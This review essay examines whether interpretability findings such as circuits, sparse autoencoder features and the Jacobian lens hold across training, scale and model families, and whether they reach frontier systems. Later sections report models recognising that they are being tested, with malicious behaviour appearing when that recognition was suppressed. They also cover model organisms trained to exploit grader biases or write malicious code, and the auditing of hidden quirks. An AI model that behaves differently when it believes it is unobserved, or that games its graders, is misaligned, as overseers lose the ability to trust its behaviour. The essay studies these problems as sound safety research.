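In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested circuit function on four tasks: indirect object identification, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and the choice between "he" and "she". At checkpoints throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance.

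The heads in the circuit changed during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head, a type that makes the model more likely to output the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 developed it. The model's performance stayed about the same. A circuit mapped at 20 billion tokens would therefore have included some of the wrong heads for the finished model.

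To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team measured three links in the indirect object circuit: from the heads that write the answer to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to those heads, and from the heads that detect repeated names to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they compared two effects on the logit difference:

importance of a link = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling every component that could feed the same point

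The result would be 100% if the expected heads accounted for the entire effect. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it was generally above 50% for all three links and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It also stayed steady after the circuit had formed, even when one head took over from another. The three steps therefore persisted through further training and held across a large increase in model size, but where the result was not far above 50%, mechanisms outside the three steps may also contribute.

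The circuits differed in detail. The 160M circuit has no duplicate token heads and detects repetition with induction heads alone, while the larger models use both. Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mainly suppress the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

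Tigges and colleagues conclude that work on small models can sometimes inform work on large ones. Their evidence is good for what they tested, but every Pythia model learned from the same data, which the team suggests may be why the models acquire abilities at similar times. They also tested only tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may have more possible solutions, which would make two models less likely to learn the same one.

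*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists other cases of recurrence in its review of earlier work. Researchers have found successor heads in several model families and, in Gemma 2B, circuits for grammatical agreement that work across languages.

### Grouped query attention

An attention head forms a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The comparison determines how much information the head copies from the value at each position. Every head in GPT-2 and Pythia has its own keys and values, but Qwen2.5 1.5B uses grouped query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory. Each of its layers has 12 heads and two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

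*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 with Pythia by removing heads in order of importance until performance on a task fell by 80%. The tasks were indirect object identification, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts that every tested model in the family knew. The table shows how many heads had to be removed for each task.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts |
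|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen circuits look far more concentrated, which Venkatesh attributes to grouped query attention. Removing all the heads in the first layer cut factual recall accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, but by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, although three sizes are too few to show how sudden the change is. For the smallest model, the paper also reports eight removals for factual recall in its text but one in its table.

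The counts may not be comparable. Venkatesh explains that removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, which is six or seven heads in these models. If one removal in Qwen counts as six or seven in Pythia, the advantage on the indirect object task disappears, but a large gap remains on facts.

The first-layer result may instead reflect damage to the model's basic processing of its input rather than to a circuit for facts, since the most important head for the indirect object task in the 1.5B and 7B models is also in the first layer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found this kind of damage in OLMo 1B, where removing five randomly chosen first-layer heads lowered accuracy at continuing series such as the days of the week by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Ruling this out in Qwen would require testing what else the model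 can no longer do without those heads.

Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete but asked Qwen questions. The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention type would require two models that differ only in that respect. For now, the study is a good reason not to assume that the number or depth of the heads in a GPT-2 circuit will be similar in a model with grouped query attention.

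A larger change in architecture rules out some comparisons. Mamba language models replace attention with a hidden state that they update as they read. Sawant and Krejčí describe a 370-million-parameter Mamba model that solves the indirect object task by shifting names one position forward and doing the main operations in the hidden state at layer 39. The model has no attention heads, so it can't have name mover heads, and researchers can compare it with GPT-2 only by what its parts do.

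### From GPT-2 and Pythia to Llama

Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They described copying and recall as competing mechanisms and found that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome, mostly by promoting or suppressing the copied word.

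*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* confirmed most of the original study's findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2, two attention heads suppress the false answer when they attend to it, and multiplying that attention by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. In Pythia, however, the words that express the relation ("was developed by") influenced the true answer more than the subject of the sentence ("iPhone"), where the original study had located the fact.

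In Llama 3.1 8B, the competition was still visible, and the false answer was again strongest at the position where it appears in the prompt. But the team didn't find a small set of heads that decides the outcome. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%, and boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer did no better.

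Llama may use more heads for the task, or the method may have missed the important ones. The team looked for them with the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores as if it were the final layer. In Llama, the lens showed almost nothing in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final score appeared in the last layer. A tool may work well on one model and poorly on another, so failing to find a circuit in a new model is weaker evidence than finding one.

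### One task in three models

Xu tested the indirect object task on three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar data. Xu used where heads attend to pick out the head types from the GPT-2 circuit, then replaced the output of each group with its average. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

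| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |

As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the S-inhibition and name mover heads. The average loss was at most 11 points. In OLMo, removing random sets matched to the name movers caused a 10-point loss, so the 17-point loss from removing the name movers themselves isn't clearly specific to those heads. The other large losses from removing either type of head are well above their controls.

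The greater-than task shows a similar contrast. All three models are right 99.6% of the time. Removing the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowers accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. Removing random heads has no noticeable effect on any of them.

An experiment of this kind can't show that the three models use different algorithms. Wang and colleagues found that disabling all the name movers in GPT-2 small does little harm because backup heads take over. By Xu's measure, the name movers would hardly count as part of the circuit even there, in the model where researchers first described them. Pythia 1B also seems to have spare capacity. Removing its name movers does no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads makes the wrong name more likely than the right one. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that both types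 of head contribute in Pythia. The three models may differ mainly in which steps have a backup.

In Xu's test, GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the original study, even though the sentences had nearly the same form. An error in Xu's set-up seems more likely than a real failure by the model. Such an error wouldn't necessarily affect the results for the other three models, but another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

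*Beyond Patching* (2026) looked for attention heads that serve many tasks. It reports a set of them in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia 160M the same method found nine heads that had an appreciable effect on only two tasks, both about gender. Random sets of nine heads did as well or better on those two tasks. The paper suggests that differences in architecture and training data may have moved the computation to later layers, and that the method is noisier on Pythia.

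*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports much better agreement. Its score is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The score between GPT-2 and Llama was 0.68 for modular arithmetic, 0.49 for factual questions and 0.38 for working out what a pronoun refers to. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

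These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much two unrelated circuits would share under the same matching procedure. The arithmetic result is also puzzling because Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gets 0% of two-digit additions right. Unless the result came from much easier sums or a larger GPT-2, it isn't clear what an arithmetic circuit in GPT-2 would explain.

### Changes of prompt within one model

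A circuit claim can fail even when the model stays the same. Besides the prompt that mentions Mary twice, Nainani and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a longer one that adds a third mention, "Mary sat on a bench". This makes Mary the more frequent name, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should output "John".

| Mentions of Mary | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit / model |
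|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's preference for "Mary" weakens as the name is repeated, but "Mary" remains its preferred answer. The isolated circuit's preference stays strong because the test keeps information about the repetition from reaching it. With three mentions of Mary, the circuit's preference is more than two and a half times as strong as the model's. Someone who checked only whether the circuit gives the right answer would have judged it a success.

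Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads each time. The original circuit has 110 connections, and each extra mention of Mary added ten. The new circuits reproduced about 77% of the model's logit difference. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its heads but not of the three-step algorithm.

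They also found part of what replaces it. Head 2 of layer 2 attends mainly to whichever of the two names comes first, whereas the order of the names plays no role in the original account. With two mentions of Mary, the model's logit difference is 2.83 when her name comes first and 1.20 when John's does.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* found larger effects of wording in the same model. When the team replaced the second sentence about the iPhone with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time instead of 5%, without any change to its heads. Boosting the two special heads also worked well only for some subjects, mainly cars and electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". For most other subjects, the model still gave the false answer more often than the true one. More than half of the original prompts were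 about cars and electronics, so the finding about the two heads partly reflected the choice of examples.

Researchers who search for a circuit using a mixture of tasks might mistake the result for one general mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 using indirect object prompts, sequence completion prompts, and an equal mixture of the two. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. But the circuit found with sequence completion prompts alone scored −0.47 on the indirect object task, which is worse than having no circuit.

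These results affect how to read comparisons between models. Venkatesh used different factual recall prompts for the two model families, so the prompts could explain some of the difference between them. A fair comparison would first measure how much a circuit changes when only the wording varies within each model.

### Matching features

Dictionaries pose the same question for latents. Latent 500 in a dictionary for Pythia has no connection with latent 500 in a dictionary for Llama, and the models' activation vectors may differ in length, so researchers can't compare directions straight away. They usually begin with behaviour:

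1. Run both models on the same text and record how active each latent is on each token.
2. For a latent a in one dictionary and a latent b in the other, calculate the correlation r between the two records.
3. Match each latent to the one in the other dictionary with the highest r.

The correlation is

r = mean[(a − ā)(b − b̄)] / (s_a · s_b)

where ā and b̄ are the average activations and s_a and s_b the standard deviations. If two latents are each active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, always at the same strength, and share 8 of those tokens, r is about 0.80.

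*Towards Universality* (2024) used this method to compare a Pythia model with a Mamba model over a million tokens. The result depends on which model's latents are being matched. Pythia latents for "red" and "blue" might both match best with a single Mamba latent for colours, but that latent has only one best match in Pythia. Taking the highest of many correlations also inflates the result, and each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidates because the study trained 24 dictionaries of 24,576 latents for Mamba.

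Researchers can also test whether the matched latents are arranged in the same way in both models. If latents for "dog", "cat" and "invoice" have partners in another model, "dog" should be closer to "cat" than to "invoice" in both. The comparison works even if the two models' vectors have different lengths. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls correlated features analogous only if the spaces they occupy are also similar by a statistically significant margin.

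The highest agreement so far comes from training one dictionary for several models instead of matching separate ones. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for base models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of latents. Because the models tokenize text differently, the team first split it into pieces at boundaries common to all four. During training, the team selected 128 latents for each piece using all the models jointly half the time and one randomly picked model the other half. The training also rewarded each model's latents for reconstructing the other models' activations.

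The team then selected latents separately for each model. The median correlation between models was 0.785. For the control, they trained a separate dictionary for each model and matched every latent to its best counterpart. The shared dictionary's correlation was 1.8 times as high, so the control's was about 0.44. In the example with 10 active tokens, the models would share nearly 8 with the shared dictionary and 4 or 5 with the control. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate ones, so it lost little accuracy.

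The control probably understates how similar the models are, since separate dictionaries differ even when trained on the same model. The shared dictionary has the opposite bias, because its training favored agreement between the models. Ognev and colleagues tried to address this by training on three of the four models, freezing the result and then fitting the fourth model to it. The correlation was again 0.785. But the fourth model's encoder was still trained on latents selected using the other three, so this only partly answers the objection.

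Descriptions of the latents transferred fairly well. Those that were clear for at least one model scored 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four, but only 17% of the evaluated latents had such a description. The latents' functions were less consistent across models. Scores for each latent's relation to the model's input and output correlated between models at 0.52 and 0.48. Two models can have a latent for the same concept but use it differently, so a dictionary match alone doesn't show that they share a circuit.

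The experiment covered English text and one depth, about 85% of the way through each model. The team also fitted one instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B, to the frozen dictionary without losing reconstruction accuracy.

### Which claims have travelled

The table sorts the main claims by how they have fared outside the model where researchers first made them.

| Claim | Outcome | Widest test |
|---|---|---|
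| Induction heads and successor heads exist | Travelled well | Several families |
| The steps of the indirect object circuit | Travelled well within one family | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B |
| When a type of head forms | Travelled well within one family | Pythia, several sizes and seeds |
| Recall competes with copying from the prompt | Travelled well | GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| What a latent responds to | Travelled in part | Four models of about 1B |
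| Which heads do a job, and in which layer | Did not travel | Seeds and checkpoints of one model |
| Which type of head a task most depends on | Did not travel | Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE |
| A few heads decide between recall and copying | Did not travel | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Circuits for multi-step reasoning or deception | Untested | None |

General descriptions of circuits have carried over to other models better than specific ones, partly because they are easier to satisfy. For example, two models with little else in common could both have some heads that copy names. Researchers need the specific claims to intervene, and they have to find the heads again to use those claims on a new model.

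Few models let researchers properly test why a claim about one model fails to hold in another. Pythia comes in several sizes and seeds, but most open models come in only one version per size. Trott also points out that developers build models for their own research or commercial purposes, so the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models.

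## Whether findings from open models hold for frontier systems

A researcher who finds a circuit in Gemma and wants to draw a conclusion about a frontier system relies on three assumptions:

1. The small model already shows the behaviour in question.
2. The mechanism behind it stays the same in a much larger model that has had more training.
3. The tool that found the mechanism also works on the larger model, so that somebody can check.

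If each of the three assumptions had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only about 51% (0.8³). Outsiders can test the assumptions on open models of different sizes, but only a frontier system's developer can test them on the system itself. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from companies studying their own models.

### A circuit in Chinchilla

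In 2023 researchers had mapped circuits mainly in models the size of GPT-2 small. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had built and kept private. They chose four-option exam questions, which smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do:

| Size | Accuracy, scored on the letter | Accuracy, scored on the answer's text |
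|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives a score of 25%. The 7B model did slightly better than that when scored on the text of the answers, but not when it had to name the letter, so it could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. On artificial questions that required no knowledge, only the 70B model did better than chance.

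The team measured how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct letter, minus the average it adds across all four letters. If a head adds 2.0 to A, 0.4 to B, 0.3 to C and 0.1 to D, the average is 0.7 and the head's net effect on A is 1.3. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the team copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

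Much of the circuit resembles the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the right letter and copy it to the output, much as name mover heads copy names. Patching single components gave some confusing results, and the team suspected that backup behaviour like GPT-2's was one reason.

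The team was less successful at explaining what the correct letter heads represent. It compressed the vectors these heads use to find the right letter to three dimensions without hurting their performance, and guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". But when random letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the dimensions must also encode something specific to A, B, C and D. Replacing the letters with numbers couldn't test the explanation, because Chinchilla itself did badly on that version.

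Patching and the other standard methods worked on a model 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, and they found familiar kinds of heads. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can repeat the experiment on Chinchilla. But a behaviour missing from small models may become common in them within two years, and this task no longer requires such a large model. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered every multiple-choice question about colours correctly. The Chinchilla team had already suspected that small models failed because such questions were rare in their training text, rather than because the task was hard.

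### Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Barez and colleagues date the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. In May of that year, Anthropic described dictionaries it had trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million latents. It had earlier trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer. In both models, many latents matched recognisable concepts, and wider dictionaries showed feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, however, one latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and others were related to deception or to security flaws in code. Outsiders could apply the method to open models but couldn't check the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic released neither the dictionaries nor the model.

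In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs and tested them on an 18-layer model. In a companion study that year, Anthropic applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents.

The best-known result concerns rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing them and switching on a latent for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a latent for a chosen word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time.

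Anthropic found latents for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Its dictionary may have missed some, or Claude Haiku may not always plan. The study also gives no numerical strength for the main intervention, so someone who tries it on an open model and sees no effect can't easily tell whether the model doesn't plan or the intervention was too weak.

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku first retrieves Texas and then Austin, according to the graphs. This visible intermediate step added to earlier work on factual recall in small models, which had mostly dealt with single steps.

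### Repeating the Haiku results on open models

Outsiders can't run any of these experiments on Haiku, but they can use the circuit-tracer library to apply the same method to open-weight models. Anthropic notes that the Gemma graphs in its release use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint account of replications and extensions. The newsletter that announced it, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), also listed open cross-layer transcoders, graphs for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and a way to intervene on latents from a web browser.

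*ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of attribution graphs, reports that other researchers found circuitry in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B very similar to Haiku's two-step circuit for the Dallas question. In both models, people identified the steps by reading the graphs by hand. The match is functional in Trott's sense, since nobody can compare where the steps occur in Haiku with where they occur in Llama. It is still the clearest case of a mechanism from a company's own model recurring in one that academics can use.

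The evidence for planning in open models is weaker. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many active latents related to rivers and streams, although the prompt didn't mention water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the latents reflect planning.

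A simpler explanation is that the model may need the idea of a river just to predict "Fork", since "North Fork" is usually the name of a river. One could distinguish the two explanations by suppressing the river latents after the model has written "Fork" and checking whether it still writes "River". The example also came from a search for interesting cases, in which a language model narrowed 1,000 graphs down to ten and the researchers picked two.

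Michael Hanna, one of the main developers of circuit-tracer, and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic have proposed a stricter standard for saying that a model plans a rhyming word. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) summarises their two conditions. A latent must represent the word before the model writes it, and it must affect whether the model writes the word. The river latents in the Gemma graph may meet the first condition, but a graph alone can't establish the second.

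### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses a new tool, the Jacobian lens, that doesn't need a dictionary. The tool improves on the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. The logit lens had shown almost nothing in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

One reason the logit lens fails is that a model may represent a concept differently at different depths. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer:

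J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

token scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position t, h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, and W_U is the matrix that turns a final vector into logits. The derivative measures how a small change in h(t) would change the final vector. Anthropic averaged this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts. If J were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

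Including later positions matters because a model often computes information before using it in its output. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model may already represent basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens identifies only candidates for the next word, whereas the Jacobian lens identifies words that the activation makes more likely at any later position.

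Anthropic reports that the words found by the lens are part of the model's reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the lens. After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but kept writing in Spanish. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model was being tested for bad behaviour, and removing these concepts sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown.

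The study also offers evidence on whether mechanisms survive further training. Anthropic compared the finished model with its base version and found this kind of internal workspace in both, but with different contents. As the finished model processed a user's message, its workspace held an assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety. A researcher who studied only a base model might therefore find the workspace but not these reactions.

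### A replication on Qwen

Anthropic gave an advance draft to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated many of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He describes the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

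| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Bands of layers, less clean than in Claude |
| Concepts shared across languages; recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
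| Planning in poems; arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and thinks the failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the results on poems and arithmetic still comes only from Claude. In Claude's poems, Anthropic could turn "the morning light" into "the coming fight" by swapping the planned rhyme, so the plan affected the word before the rhyme as well.

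The result on factual recall is harder to interpret. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might work out "France" and then "Paris". But the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for capital cities, so that swapping "France" changes the answer without a second step. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer in the layers where the reasoning seems to happen, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better in those layers. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris. The Dallas result in Llama suggests that open models can do two-step recall, so the difference between Sonnet and Qwen may come from the questions or the tool.

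The replication also found something that wasn't in the Anthropic paper. On ambiguous sentences, such as a pun or the first line of a poem, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Suppressing them made Qwen less likely to recognise the joke or the rhyme. The team suspects that other models have similar representations, but the lens can show a concept only if it corresponds to a single token, and Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda calls these results preliminary. The team used two hand-picked prompts for each kind of text, and strong suppression can simply damage a model.

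The lens spread quickly because it takes little compute. It requires one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, and Nanda's team used 25 prompts of 128 tokens. For a model with 5,000 dimensions, that is 125,000 passes over 16 million tokens, and the same passes cover every layer. A single Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 4 billion tokens. Within months, *J-Space* had explained a small example on an open model step by step, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) was using the lens as a standard tool. No earlier company study of a commercial model had been so easy for outsiders to try on their own models.

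### Behaviours that small models may lack

All the successful replications so far concern things that fairly small models do, such as recalling facts or handling several languages. The behaviours that most worry safety researchers, including long reasoning, tool use, and recognising a test, tend to need more capable models.

Long reasoning is a problem for the methods as much as for the choice of model. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, so a full account of a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers would need 10,000 graphs, plus an explanation of how they fit together. Outsiders can study reasoning of this length in many open-weight models, but the tools they took from work on GPT-2 and Haiku can't explain reasoning nearly that long.

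The evidence for tool use is mostly a single example. When Sonnet 4.5 received suspicious results from a web search, the Jacobian lens showed words like "fake" and "injection" before the model had mentioned any suspicion. An injection is text planted on a web page to give the model instructions. Nanda was impressed because he wouldn't have guessed from the output alone that the model suspected one.

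He is more cautious about the experiments on recognising a test. If researchers suppress "fake" and "fictional", the model also becomes less likely to write these words, and a model that doesn't write that a scenario is fake will reason differently afterwards. The behaviour might therefore change because of what the model can say, which would tell researchers little about what it had recognised. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

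### Models trained to show a behaviour

Researchers who want to study a behaviour in a model that lacks it can train the model to show it. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Because they know which behaviour they trained in, they can check whether a tool detects it. Anthropic also did this with the Jacobian lens, which returned "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

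Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether such tests are too easy. At LASR Labs, a research programme in London, they trained 61 models from two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each trained model had one of three harmless quirks: stating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when the subject was food, or bringing up submarines when the subject was military.

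They instilled each quirk in seven ways:

- In the integrated version, they altered part of the data in OLMo's own preference training, a stage in which the model learns to favour one of two responses. Among the seven, this is the closest to how a quirk might arise in a real model.
- In the other six, they trained a finished model further on preference pairs, on example conversations, or on documents that mention the quirk indirectly, each with and without unrelated text mixed in.

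A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the team adjusted the training until the models in each family showed their quirk about equally often. With a few exceptions, their rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. Building the integrated version requires the original training data, so the main experiments used OLMo, a fully open model.

The team then tried steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They had also tried sparse autoencoders but left them out of the main results because they got so little valid signal from them.

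The training method strongly affected how easily a tool detected a quirk. The integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, mixing in unrelated text made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and no different in any real way in four. Retraining on the same data in a different order changed little, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences, though the team could test this only on the cake models.

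The largest drop came from a further step, in which the team trained 96 student models to imitate the trained models' responses. Each student had a different base from its teacher.

| Models | Quirk found by activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
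| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

A laboratory would report a success rate seven times as high if it tested its oracle only on directly trained models than if it tested only on student models, although both show the same quirks. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a trace of the artificial data in the model, which a student doesn't pick up because it learns from responses in its teacher's ordinary style.

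*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined 19 of the same models and found side effects that varied with the training method. For instance, training on documents left detectable traces in the activations, and training on a mixture of quirky and ordinary conversations made models worse at chat. The paper also retrained 80 models from another collection with preference pairs. In both collections, how well tools recovered the planted behaviour correlated with measures of how natural the model still was. Some past successes may therefore have come from detecting signs of recent training, which a frontier system with a hidden motive wouldn't necessarily have. This caution also applies to Anthropic's "reward" and "secretly" examples.

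The strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* came from comparing a trained model with the model it started from, which an auditor of a frontier system often doesn't have. The findings may also not carry over because the study's models are too small for sophisticated behaviour and their quirks are harmless. Szablewski and colleagues say the next step should be tests on larger models with quirks relevant to safety.

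### Strong weights, few dictionaries

Academics' reliance on small models is harder to excuse because more capable open models are available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and published its study of the model in July 2026, more than nine months later. If Epoch's estimate is about right, outsiders could by then download a model at least as capable as Sonnet 4.5. But an average lag is weak evidence about any particular behaviour, and a model with the same test scores may still have learned different mechanisms.

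Few outsiders can run an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and those who can will find few dictionaries for it. Neuronpedia now lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, as well as Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. Individual researchers made most of these, including David Chanin, who made several. Their work keeps dictionaries fairly current for models that fit on one or two graphics cards. For the largest open-weight models, there doesn't seem to be a released set of SAEs covering every layer, let alone a set of transcoders.

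Memory and engineering requirements help explain the gap, along with computing time. Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion at a time. On the assumptions used earlier for Gemma 2 9B, running half of the Qwen model over 8 billion tokens would take roughly 94 hours of H100 time, less than twice as long as for Gemma. But all the weights have to be in memory, which takes about 800 gigabytes, so a group would need a server with eight or more of the best processors and engineers who can train dictionaries on it.

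The Jacobian lens partly makes up for the shortage. Nanda's team tried it on Qwen3.5-397B with four prompts, which took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and the results looked reasonable on a quick check. The lens shows which concepts are present at each layer but not how the model computed them. To find a circuit in a model this large, researchers still have to patch it component by component, as the Chinchilla team did, or train transcoders.

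### The dispute over relevance

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether findings from open models hold for frontier systems. Some defend small models as the best place to learn what an explanation requires. If they train a small network to compute a known logical formula, they can check whether it learned the formula or a shortcut, and whether a second network learned the same thing. They accept that some mechanisms appear only at scale, but argue that nobody can recognise a complete explanation of a large model without first having seen one of a small model. The Chinchilla study gives them some support. After finding heads that give the right answer, it changed the answer letters to test whether its explanation still predicted the result, and found that the explanation was incomplete. The habit of testing explanations this way comes from work on small models.

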